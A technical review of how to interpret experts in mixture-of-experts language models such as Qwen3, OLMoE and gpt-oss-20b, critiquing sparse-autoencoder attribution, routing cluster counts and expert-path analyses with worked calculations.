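An ablation can also search for an expert's roles without starting from a chosen concept. Researchers would remove a single expert, run the model on a large random sample of text, and record how much worse it predicts each token. They would then sample the damaged predictions in proportion to the damage, and a reader who doesn't know the expert's proposed label would sort them into themes. If 90% of the damage fits one theme, the expert has close to one role in the model's predictions. If the label covers only 40%, the remaining passages show what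 it missed.

Removing each expert in turn would be practical for OLMoE. Running the model on a million tokens once for each of its 1,024 experts takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or between seven and eight hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. The main weakness is that other experts can compensate. If a second expert also handles recipes, removing the first may do little damage on recipes, and they will seem a smaller part of the first expert's role than they are. Removing pairs of experts would catch some of these cases, but a single layer has 2,016 pairs. A complementary method that takes less compute is to leave the expert in place and break down its output.

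## Splitting an expert's output into learned features

An expert's output in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a list of 2,048 numbers with no obvious individual meaning. To interpret these outputs, Zhuo and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole mixture-of-experts layer, then calculate how much of each latent's activation comes from each expert. They describe an expert by the latents whose activation comes mainly from that expert. The method doesn't require choosing concepts in advance. It also leaves every expert in place, so other experts can't compensate for a missing one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had earlier used a similar method to attribute latents to attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer.

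### Why the split is exact

The layer's output y is the sum of the selected experts' outputs E_j, each multiplied by its routing weight g_j:

y = Σ_j g_j E_j

The autoencoder's encoder has a direction w_i and a constant b_i for each latent i. It computes the latent's pre-activation, which is its value before the encoder sets all but the largest values to zero:

z_i = w_i · y + b_i

This is an affine function, meaning that it only multiplies y by fixed numbers, adds up the results and adds a constant. The dot product of w_i with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so

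z_i = Σ_j g_j (w_i · E_j) + b_i

Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution to the latent, and the constant b_i belongs to no expert. The derivation involves no approximation.

Suppose the router selects three experts with routing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the dot products of their outputs with the latent's encoder direction are 2, 1 and −1.

| Expert | Routing weight | Encoder product | Contribution | After dropping negatives | Fraction |
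|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, so if the constant is −0.1, the pre-activation is 1.0. Each fraction is a positive contribution divided by 1.3, the sum of the positive contributions.

Zhuo and colleagues drop negative contributions because they can observe only some of them. A strongly negative contribution usually keeps a latent inactive, and they record contributions only to active latents, so the negative values that remain are a biased sample. Dropping these values means that an expert's description omits the concepts it suppresses. If expert 72 contributed to latents about algorithms and also suppressed legal language, its description would mention only the algorithms.

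The split is exact only for a latent's pre-activation. Whether the latent is active also depends on the other latents, because the encoder keeps only the 100 highest per token. An expert can therefore switch a latent off by raising a hundred others above it, and the split doesn't capture that either.

### From one token to a dominant set

To describe an expert's general role, Zhuo and colleagues average its fractions over a large corpus, then rescale the averages to sum to 1 across all experts. Tokens where the latent is inactive count as zero, but the rescaling cancels their effect. The result, which they call the contribution fraction, is in effect an expert's average share of the latent over the tokens where the latent is active.

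An expert "dominates" a latent if its contribution fraction is at least 0.2, so at most five experts can dominate the same latent. An expert's dominant set contains all the latents it dominates. Zhuo and colleagues point out that 0.2 is far above 1/128, or about 0.008, the fraction each expert would get from an even split across the layer. The threshold is less demanding than this comparison suggests, because only eight experts run on each token. If the same eight always shared a latent equally, each would have a fraction of 0.125.

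The average gives weak and strong activations the same weight. Suppose a latent is active on ten tokens. On nine of them its activation is 0.1 and comes entirely from expert A, while on the tenth it is 10 and comes entirely from expert B. Expert A has a contribution fraction of 0.9 and so counts as dominating the latent, even though expert B supplies 92% of the total activation.

### The results in Qwen3

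Zhuo and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of the 48-layer model. Each autoencoder has 1,048,576 latents and was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens. They calculated the contribution fractions on a separate set of 1.5 billion tokens, on which every latent was active at least once.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the autoencoder leaves unexplained | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |
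| Latents with no dominating expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Latents with exactly one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Latents with two or more | 35.6% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| Latents per expert, mean | 10,786 | 9,170 | 11,439 |
| Latents per expert, smallest set | 362 | 224 | 83 |
| Pairs of experts that share no latent | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

Contributions are more concentrated than routing weights. In layer 30, the largest of the eight routing weights averages 0.23, but the largest of the eight contributions to an active latent averages 51% of the total. Part of this difference would appear even if no expert specialised, because sorting puts whichever contribution happens to be largest first. If eight experts had equal routing weights and their contributions were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total. The counts of dominating experts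 are better evidence of specialisation, because they are based on the same expert's contributions across every token on which a latent is active, so chance differences tend to average out.

To measure how much two dominant sets overlap, Zhuo and colleagues divide the number of latents the sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap is about 0.0001 in all three layers. For two sets of average size in layer 30, that is about two shared latents, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 80. The overlap is concentrated in a few pairs. Twenty pairs in layer 30 have an overlap above 0.05, and in 19 of them the experts have related roles, such as two that handle punctuation. Only 12.8% of all pairs are related in this way, so the pattern is unlikely to be accidental.

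### What the latents are about

None of these figures measure what a latent means. To study that, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each dominant set in layer 30 and had GPT-5.5 write a short explanation of each. They gave it the five contexts in which the latent is most active, five random contexts from the rest, and the tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses. They added the random contexts because the top ones were often so similar that the explanations described their shared wording instead of the latent's general role.

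They then named a theme for each of four experts and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each explanation fit it. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also judged the explanations of 2,000 latents from the dominant sets of the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
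| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These experts clearly specialise on themes much narrower than "code" or "mathematics". It is less clear how pure they are, because the shares don't show how many themes make up the rest. Expert 76 would have 2.0 effective themes if the rest were one other theme, and 6.7 if it were twenty equal ones. Zhuo and colleagues also picked these four experts to illustrate specialisation and report no theme shares for the other 124, so a typical expert may well be less pure.

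Zhuo and colleagues describe Expert 72 as mixed. Its latents fall into two themes, algorithms and data structures on one side and exercise and health on the other. The tokens it receives are mostly words such as "the" and "of". After removing the five most common function words and weighting the rest by how informative they are about the expert, they could still barely make out the algorithm theme. The latents reveal that theme because some are active only at particular points in an algorithm. In this case, the method made an expert look less pure than its tokens did, which is a good reason to take the method seriously.

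GPT-5.5 also wrote a label of at most nine words for each of the 128 experts, and at least a dozen of these labels join themes with no obvious connection:

| Expert | Label |
|---|---|
| 3 | Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics |
| 62 | mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology |
| 65 | biblical references, fiction franchises and SVG path coordinates |
| 70 | programming string manipulation and recipes |
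| 72 | coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness |
| 111 | Python competitive programming and Star Wars |
| 119 | sports, games, gambling, and number theory |

The true number of mixed experts could be higher. GPT-5.5 wrote each label from a list of up to 200 common words in the explanations, not from the explanations themselves, and was told to ignore rare words and drop any theme that didn't fit within the limit. An expert with one main theme and thirty small ones would get a clean label. The number could also be lower, because some of these pairs might share something that a list of words doesn't show. For example, algorithm tutorials and exercise guides both describe steps to repeat, but Zhuo and colleagues don't test whether expert 72 responds to that.

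They claim that experts have "fine-grained specialization" and that most experts' explanations concentrate on a few themes. Both claims can be true even if an expert has more than one meaning.

### One dominator per latent

The finding that 57% to 62% of latents have exactly one dominating expert measures exclusivity, not purity, and could be just as true of experts with no coherent meaning. If the latents in layer 30 were randomly reassigned to experts, keeping each latent's number of dominating experts the same, 62.1% would still have exactly one. But the Java expert's latents would now be a random mixture, with perhaps 2% about Java. If the whole layer were treated as a single expert, every latent would have exactly one dominating expert, with a contribution fraction of 1, even though that expert would handle everything the layer does.

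The small overlap between dominant sets is partly a result of the threshold. At 0.2, most latents have only one or two dominating experts, which leaves few latents for any pair of experts to share. Above 0.5, no latent could have two dominating experts, so no pair could share any. A lower threshold would let pairs share more latents. Reporting the overlap at several thresholds would help, as would comparing the experts' contribution fractions without a threshold.

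### Minor contributions and rare latents

The threshold also removes an expert's small contributions. Suppose every latent has one unit of activation, and an expert supplies 90% of it for 1,000 Java latents and 15% for 20,000 latents for other subjects. The expert's dominant set contains only Java latents. But it contributes 900 units to Java latents and 3,000 to the others, so Java makes up only 23% of its total contribution. Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much of an expert's total contribution goes to latents outside its dominant set, so we can't tell whether real experts resemble this one.

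Another problem is that the theme shares give every latent the same weight, however often it is active. An expert might dominate 90 Java latents, each active on 10 tokens per million, and 10 punctuation latents, each active on 10,000. Its theme share for Java would be 90%, even though the punctuation latents account for 99% of the activations.

How latents are weighted can change the result of comparing two autoencoders. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. It matched the latents of one with those of the other and measured how much the matched latents' activation patterns disagreed. It weighted latents by energy, the average of the squared activation, so latents that are often or strongly active count for more. In one small language model, it tested whether the disagreement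 is larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors from zero with energy weights and 1.5 with equal weights.

They also found that low-energy latents are harder to reproduce. In three other small models, the latents that together hold 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while those holding half the energy accounted for only 16% to 29%. Weighting all latents equally therefore relies heavily on latents that might not appear in another training run. If the same is true of the Qwen3 autoencoders, retraining an autoencoder could noticeably change a theme share based on equal weights.

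A simple change would fix both problems: add up each expert's positive contributions to all latents, including those it doesn't dominate, and calculate what fraction of the total goes to each theme. The contributions are in comparable units because Zhuo and colleagues rescale every latent's output direction to length 1. Most of the extra work would be explaining more latents, since a fair sample would have to include those the expert affects without dominating. These fractions would come much closer to measuring purity than a share of latents does, and Zhuo and colleagues could report them for all 128 experts.

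Even this measure would miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues report themes only for layer 30, where the unexplained variance is 25.1%, the highest of the three. That figure is an average, so the autoencoder could be reconstructing one expert's output well and another's badly.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

An expert in layer 30 dominates 9,170 latents on average. This number follows almost entirely from the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the expert handles. The dictionary has 1,048,576 latents, and each is dominated by about 1.12 of the 128 experts on average. With 32,768 latents and the same average, an expert would dominate about 290.

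A larger autoencoder can add both latents that carry new information and latents that represent existing information in finer detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes for GPT-2 by inserting latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already represented there. A latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary predicts which will happen. Using a cut-off of 0.7, they classed 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary as new compared with a dictionary of 768. The other 879 mostly represented information from the smaller dictionary in finer detail.

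Researchers call this refinement feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B that has two latents for tokens beginning with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. Using a single latent for both would not be wrong either, but it would give a different count of features.

Splitting latents can raise an expert's theme share without any change in the expert. If an expert dominates ten latents about Java and ten about recipes, its Java share is 50%. If a larger dictionary splits each Java latent into nine and leaves the recipe latents alone, the share rises to 90%. This could easily happen if the autoencoder's training text contains much more code than cooking, because extra latents for common subjects can reduce the reconstruction error more. Zhuo and colleagues took a quarter of their training data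 from step-by-step reasoning text and another eighth from instruction-following examples. In layer 30, they grouped 28 experts under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning, while only one label mentions art. They suggest that Qwen's training data may explain this imbalance, but the autoencoder's training data may also contribute.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latents' output directions and found that a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. If one expert writes "scientist" and another writes "German", a small dictionary might have a separate latent for each, with one dominating expert per latent. In a larger dictionary, a latent for Einstein would have both as dominating experts. The size of the dictionary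 can therefore change whether the same experts look exclusive.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct set of units, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. For comparing experts, it would make sense to repeat the analysis with several sizes and trust only the results that hold across them. The difference between the geometry expert and the arithmetic expert might be one such result. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows why an autoencoder can be expected to split "maths" into finer parts such as geometry and topology. But the autoencoder is trained without information about which expert produced each output, so splitting alone doesn't explain why the geometry latents belong mostly to one expert and the arithmetic latents to another.

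### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues describe a more serious fault, which they call feature absorption. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" and is active on most words that do, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" is active instead and also carries the first-letter information. This happens because "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can use one latent instead of two and still reconstruct the vector.

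Absorption can hide an expert's work from the exact split. Suppose expert P writes the "starts with S" direction on every such word, expert Q writes the "short" direction, the two directions are at right angles, and both experts write with strength 1. In the simplest arrangement with absorption, the autoencoder has these two latents:

| Latent | Encoder reads | Decoder writes | Value on "snake" | Value on "short" |
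|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | S direction minus "short" direction | S direction | 1 | 0 |
| Specific | "short" direction | S direction plus "short" direction | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect on both words. On "short", only the specific latent is active, and its encoder doesn't respond to P's output. The split therefore attributes the latent entirely to Q, even though P produced half of the output. An expert that outputs a general feature can lose credit on every word that has its own latent in the dictionary.

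Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it became more common as dictionaries grew wider and used fewer latents per token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a larger comparison that found average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. The dictionaries for Qwen3 are 16 times as wide as the widest that Chanin and colleagues tested on Gemma, so absorption could be common in them, but nobody has measured it. Zhuo and colleagues list both splitting and absorption as limitations.

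Narrow dictionaries tend to merge features that often occur together, so making dictionaries smaller isn't a solution. A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the latents are right. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known features. None recovered all the features, even though their reconstructions were nearly perfect.

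### Many latents for one continuous concept

A model may represent a continuous concept, such as an angle or the time of day, as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An autoencoder can cover this shape with many latents, each active on a small piece of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this tiling and describes two forms. In one, nearby pieces have almost entirely separate latents, and in the other, many redundant latents are active at each point.

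A single continuous feature could take up a very large number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated how an ideal autoencoder would divide its latents between one common continuous feature and many simple ones. In one setting, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because the other 97 million latents all went to the continuous one. An expert that handled only that feature would be monosemantic, even though its output would be split across 97 million latents.

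Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders do this. When they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points varied in both direction and distance from the centre, the autoencoders didn't tile the shapes, and extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. If real features also vary in both ways, the problem may be small. Either way, the number of latents in a dominant set is a poor measure of how many meanings an expert has until someone groups the latents that belong to the same concept. Lasy and colleagues group latents by meaning, but they study the latents that predict routing.

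### An autoencoder for a single expert

Researchers could train a separate autoencoder on a single expert's output instead of using one dictionary for the whole layer. The training data would then include all of that expert's output, even the small contributions that the threshold removes. Absorption could still occur among the expert's own features, but a latent driven by another expert could no longer absorb them.

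Training a separate autoencoder for each expert would take more work. Three layers of Qwen3 would need 384 autoencoders instead of three, and an average expert receives only one token in 16. Latents from different experts would also be hard to compare, because each expert would have its own dictionary. Feature splitting would remain a problem too, since training would probably put most of a dictionary's 10,000 latents to use even for a very pure expert.

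One could compare experts by how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, since an expert that outputs only a few features should need few latents. A useful control would be an expert with random weights that receives the same tokens, because label scores for autoencoders trained on random networks can be about as high as those for trained ones. If the random expert's latents were just as varied and easy to describe, those properties would reflect the text the router sends and not what the trained expert has learned to output. Mixing the outputs of two trained experts would show how much a second role changes the error curve.

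The exact split also extends to individual neurons without another autoencoder. Yang and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward network, in which each neuron's activation is multiplied by its expert's routing weight. An expert's output is therefore a sum over its neurons, and so is its contribution to a latent. For expert 72, this would show whether the neurons that drive the algorithm latents also drive the fitness latents. If the neurons are different, the expert is two smaller units that share a router score, but if they are the same, the two themes may have more in common than their labels suggest.

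### Why this says little about rank-one experts

An expert's output can vary in at most as many independent directions as the expert has neurons. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so its outputs for different inputs can point in very different directions. A rank-one expert has one neuron, so all its outputs are multiples of the same vector v.

An autoencoder trained on these outputs would need only one latent, or two if the number can also be negative, whether the expert responds to one concept or to fifty. We therefore cannot distinguish these two cases by analyzing the output alone.

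A dictionary for the whole layer doesn't help much. The expert's contribution to latent i is its routing weight times its neuron's activation times w_i · v, and w_i · v is fixed. If w_i · v is 0.8 for one latent and 0.4 for another, the expert always contributes twice as much to the first as to the second. It may be the largest contributor to many latents or none, depending on the dictionary and the other experts' outputs. In the output sense, every rank-one expert has one meaning by construction, even if v blends several features. Whether the expert is used for one concept or many depends on which tokens the router sends it and how strongly its neuron responds to them.

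## Counting the distinct features that send tokens to an expert

Which tokens the router sends also matters for larger experts. Lasy and colleagues find the features that lead the router to select an expert, sort them by meaning and count the groups. The count is direct evidence that experts are mixed in the routing sense, but it depends partly on choices that have little to do with the experts.

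### One domain or several unrelated ones

A common explanation for the success of mixture-of-experts models is that their experts specialise. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, each expert handles one coherent domain, such as medical text or the translation of Romance languages. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, each expert handles several micro-domains, which are narrow and largely unrelated categories.

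If a layer had as many experts as micro-domains, each expert could handle one and the two hypotheses would agree. Real layers have far fewer experts, so micro-domains have to share them, and the hypotheses differ about which micro-domains share an expert. Anatomy might share one with diseases and surgery, or with electronic circuits.

Lasy and colleagues found experts of the second kind. One responds to "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another to "medical conditions" and "electronic components". They randomly picked the gpt-oss-20b expert that responds to bruises, technical writing, brand names and diodes, so it is better evidence than a hand-picked example, but it is only one expert.

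### Interference inside an expert

One argument for superposed specialisation is that unrelated micro-domains are rarely active together, so they interfere little inside an expert. This argument draws on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which features that often occurred together had orthogonal directions.

The premise is true of documents, but an expert processes one token at a time, so two features interfere inside it only if both are active on the same token. "Java import statements" and "JDBC generated keys" are closely related, yet few tokens belong to both, so they could share an expert with about as little interference as directives and spices. Attention copies information about the surrounding text into each token's vector, which may make related features overlap on more tokens than unrelated ones. The argument holds only if that difference is large. Lasy and colleagues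 don't measure it, but they could by counting how often pairs of latents are active on the same token and comparing pairs with similar meanings to pairs with dissimilar ones.

### Load balancing over small batches

The other argument is that a load-balancing penalty that covers only a few documents at a time makes the router spread each subject over many experts.

It is unclear whether batches are small enough for this. OLMoE's training batches held 4 million tokens, enough for a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens each, and OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. But developers can compute the penalty separately on small portions of a batch, called micro-batches, in which case the size of the micro-batch matters instead. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that, at every layer, routers balanced over the whole batch concentrated their choices within a domain on fewer experts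 than routers balanced over micro-batches. This supports the premise that balancing over fewer tokens spreads a subject across more experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest a mechanism. They write each token's vector as

h_i = μ + ξ_i

where μ is the part that all tokens in the batch share and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. The shared part pushes every token towards the same experts, which makes their use unequal. They prove, for a simplified penalty and small router scores, that the penalty is close to its minimum only if μ adds about the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount to every score changes no selection, so the router in effect ignores μ. In a batch of medical text, μ would include whatever marks the text as medical.

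Some trained models fit this account. The routers of gpt-oss-20b respond weakly to the direction that a text's tokens share, while those of Trinity-Mini, a model balanced without such a penalty, show no sign of suppressing it. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, so the penalty may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues offer this mechanism only as a possible explanation and haven't tested it by training models.

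Even if the premise holds, it doesn't imply superposed specialisation. Every document contains commas, verbs and names, so an expert that took all the commas could receive its share of tokens in every batch and still have one meaning. Narrow balancing gives a reason to expect experts that cut across subjects, but not experts that combine unrelated micro-domains. It also can't be the only cause of mixing, because the Qwen Team balanced Qwen3 over the whole batch and Zhuo and colleagues still found an expert in it for both algorithms and fitness.

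### The cluster count

Lasy and colleagues test the hypotheses in four steps:

1. For each expert, take the 20 SAE latents that contribute most to its selection, using the routing margin.
2. Have a language model explain each latent from the passages on which it is most active.
3. Turn each explanation into a vector with a small text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into about 50 groups with k-means.
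4. Count the groups that contain at least one of the expert's 20 latents.

Latents are a reasonable stand-in for what the router responds to. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers used the latents active on a token to predict whether the router selects a given expert, and reached a mean F1 of 0.73. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.30, and predictions from an equally sparse set of the residual stream's entries scored 0.59.

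The average count was 11.3 groups per expert in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, the deepest layer they tested in each model. They interpret the domain hypothesis as predicting a count of 1 and the superposed hypothesis as predicting a count approaching 20.

A count of 20 is not what chance would give, however. If each latent fell at random into one of 50 equally large groups, it would miss a particular group with probability 49/50. All 20 latents would miss that group with probability (49/50)^20, or 0.668, so the expected number of occupied groups is

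50 × (1 − (49/50)^20) = 16.6

The real experts are therefore more coherent than random sets of latents, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge. The same formula gives 11.2 with 15 groups in place of 50, and 10.8 with 14, so the average expert's latents are about as varied as uniform draws from 14 or 15 of the 50 groups.

An even spread is only one way to reach such a count:

| How the 20 latents fall | Expected number of groups |
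|---|---|
| All in one group | 1.0 |
| Nine in one group, eleven at random among the other 49 | 10.9 |
| Eight in one group, twelve at random among the other 49 | 11.7 |
| At random among 15 groups | 11.2 |
| At random among all 50 groups | 16.6 |

An expert with more than 40% of its top latents on a single theme could have the same count as an expert with no main theme. Publishing the number of latents in each group would distinguish these cases.

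### Whether eleven groups is too many for one domain

The domain hypothesis can hold even if the count is above 1. Lasy and colleagues define a domain as a cluster of similar micro-domains, so a medical expert could reasonably have separate groups of latents for anatomy, drugs and laboratory methods. Its count would be 3, the same as if those groups were as unrelated as directives and spices.

Load balancing also makes a count of 1 hard to reach. An average expert in either model receives an eighth of all tokens. If every token belonged to exactly one of 50 equally common groups, an average expert would receive tokens from at least 6.25 groups. Real tokens have many active latents from different groups, so this isn't a strict minimum, but a benchmark of about six seems fairer than one. The observed counts are roughly midway between six and the count expected by chance.

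A better test would check whether an expert's groups are related. One could repeat the clustering with only ten groups, where the count expected by chance is 8.8. An expert's count will fall well below 8.8 if its eleven original groups are neighbours, because many of them will merge, and will stay close to 8.8 if they are unrelated.

Another problem is that each latent can appear in only one expert's list. The router of gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per token, so a latent for diseases may help select all four but count for only one. The lists for the other three must then include other latents, perhaps from other subjects, which can raise those experts' counts even if the experts are no more mixed. The effect may be small, because the 32 lists for a layer use only 640 of 131,072 latents and other medical latents may be available. Repeating the count without this restriction would show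 how much it matters.

The groups also depend on how the explanations are worded. For the randomly chosen expert, one latent's explanation mentions symbols and punctuation in code and scientific notation, and another's mentions punctuation and symbols in code, citations and mathematics. The language model that described the whole expert treated them as one pattern, but a clustering algorithm might separate them. It might also group two latents because both explanations contain the word "punctuation". Lasy and colleagues chose the number of groups with the silhouette coefficient, which compares an item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. This method picks the best of the numbers tried, even if all of them separate the explanations poorly.

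The count also doesn't reflect how often each latent helps to select the expert. One latent might do so on a thousand times as many tokens as another, yet each can add one group. The attribution scores that Lasy and colleagues use to choose the latents already reflect this difference. Dividing the scores among the groups and calculating the effective number of themes would use that information.

The baseline of 16.6 relies on the simplification that all 50 groups are equally large, which favours the domain hypothesis because it may make the experts look more coherent than they are. If five of the 50 groups held half of all latents, the baseline would fall to 13.4, and the real experts would look much closer to random. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give the right baseline.

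The count is good evidence that an average expert in these two layers doesn't respond to just one narrow theme. It is weaker evidence that an expert's themes are unrelated, which is the distinguishing claim of the superposed hypothesis. The mixed experts show that some experts do respond to unrelated themes, but not how common this is.

### Two further checks on routing

Lasy and colleagues also looked for specialisation by source of text, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, such as GitHub and ArXiv. For each expert, they divided a source's share of the expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means no preference for the source. An expert that runs on an eighth of all tokens can have a ratio of at most 8, which it reaches if it receives every token from the source.

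Some experts had a strong bias towards GitHub or ArXiv, but most ratios stayed close to 1, so it's unlikely that experts typically divide the text by source. As Lasy and colleagues also note, experts could still specialise in punctuation or parts of speech, which occur in every source.

Lasy and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the number of latents needed to predict routing. The classifiers for layer 20 had an F1 of 0.28 when given only the strongest latent on each token and 0.79 when given 128 latents. They consider this consistent with polysemantic experts. A monosemantic expert could produce the same pattern, though, because an autoencoder can split one concept into many latents. Whether an expert is selected also depends on the scores of the other 31 experts, and the strongest latent may carry little information about those scores.

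A high count could also mean that routing depends little on meaning. Lasy and colleagues reply that such a router would be inefficient, whereas these models perform well. But performance is weak evidence, because the small models of Ternovtsii and Bilak predicted text almost as well with fixed random router centroids as with learned ones. A better reply is that real experts occupy fewer groups than they would by chance.

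### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Wang and colleagues argue that apparent specialisation reflects the geometry of the model's vectors and is not a property of the routing mechanism. A linear router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P to get the scores. For two tokens, the scores therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂), and

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, they must have nearly the same scores. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that considers mainly the directions in which real vectors vary, and they confirm the pattern in five trained models.

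But tokens with very different vectors had similar scores in some cases and different scores in others. The paper's abstract calls similarity of vectors "necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in the use of experts, but these results support only the claim that it is sufficient.

This is compatible with both hypotheses. Neighbouring micro-domains will tend to share experts, as the domain hypothesis predicts, but distant ones can too. If spices point along (1, 0) and preprocessor directives along (0, 1), an expert whose router direction is (0.71, 0.71) gives both a score of 0.71, even though they are at right angles. The geometry explains how an expert can be mixed, but not how many experts are mixed.

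It does weaken one kind of evidence for specialised experts. The inequality holds for any matrix, including a random one, so we can't infer that a router has learned domains from the fact that similar texts use similar experts. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, compared 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". If two tokens have o selected experts in common, out of k selected from N, their overlap score is

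(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

The term k²/N is the number of shared items expected by chance, so the score is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical selections. In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word kept its meaning than when its meaning changed. The result was the same in a second test, which replaced a word with either a synonym or a word with a different meaning.

That is much broader evidence than the single test with "bank", and it shows that routing depends on meaning and not only on the token. But the vectors already differ between the two senses of "carry", so even an untrained linear router might separate them. The comparison also doesn't measure purity, because it doesn't show what else the selected experts receive.

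Wang and colleagues ran solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition math problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems by the same language model. The way a solution is written seems to affect routing as much as the problem does. This is a reason not to guess an expert's role from the topic of a text, but it isn't evidence that experts are polysemantic. A monosemantic expert that only closed brackets would also follow a solution's style rather than its subject.

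### From single experts to sequences of experts

Even if each expert responds to several features, a sequence of experts could still be specific to one. For example, if one expert handles food and brand names, and an expert in the next layer handles food and tools, a token that passes through both is probably about food.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, claim that this happens in real models. They begin by splitting each token's vector in two:

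h = h_vis + h_blind

The router takes the dot product of h with one direction per expert. The visible part, h_vis, is the projection of h onto the space that those directions span, and the blind part is the rest of h. For example, if a router uses only the first two entries of the vector (3, 4, 5), the visible part is (3, 4, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to 50 would not change any router score. The split is exact and needs no training.

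Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts and vectors with 2,880 entries, so at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions are visible to the router. Across six models, a classifier using only the visible part predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. A classifier using only the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65% to 75% of the time. Each router therefore seems to use different information, much of which was invisible to the previous layer's router.

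Ye and colleagues then recorded each token's top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, over about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. They call the sequence of nine experts the token's path. One path groups "overseas" with two Chinese words of similar meaning, and another groups "cholesterol" and "sugar" with the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon tends to follow different paths depending on whether it appears in a Python type annotation, before a list or in a clock time.

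### Whether paths faced the same test

The examples are striking, but Ye and colleagues tested paths much less strictly than Lasy's team tested experts. Nine layers of 32 experts allow 32⁹ paths, or about 35 trillion. Any fine enough division of the tokens will have pure groups, since tokens sent to the same experts in nine consecutive layers probably have very similar vectors. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, which reduces this problem a little, but that fraction can still be a very large number of paths.

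The figures in the paper also don't come from exact paths. To compare the two parts of the vector, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer by k-means, separately for the visible part, the blind part and the full vector. They grouped tokens with the same sequence of clusters across the nine layers, sampled 100 of these groups for each version, and removed the roughly 5% that an automated rater found uninterpretable. In a sample of ten tokens per group, they counted the different tokens:

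| Clusters based on | Different tokens out of ten |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Full vector | 1.4 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |

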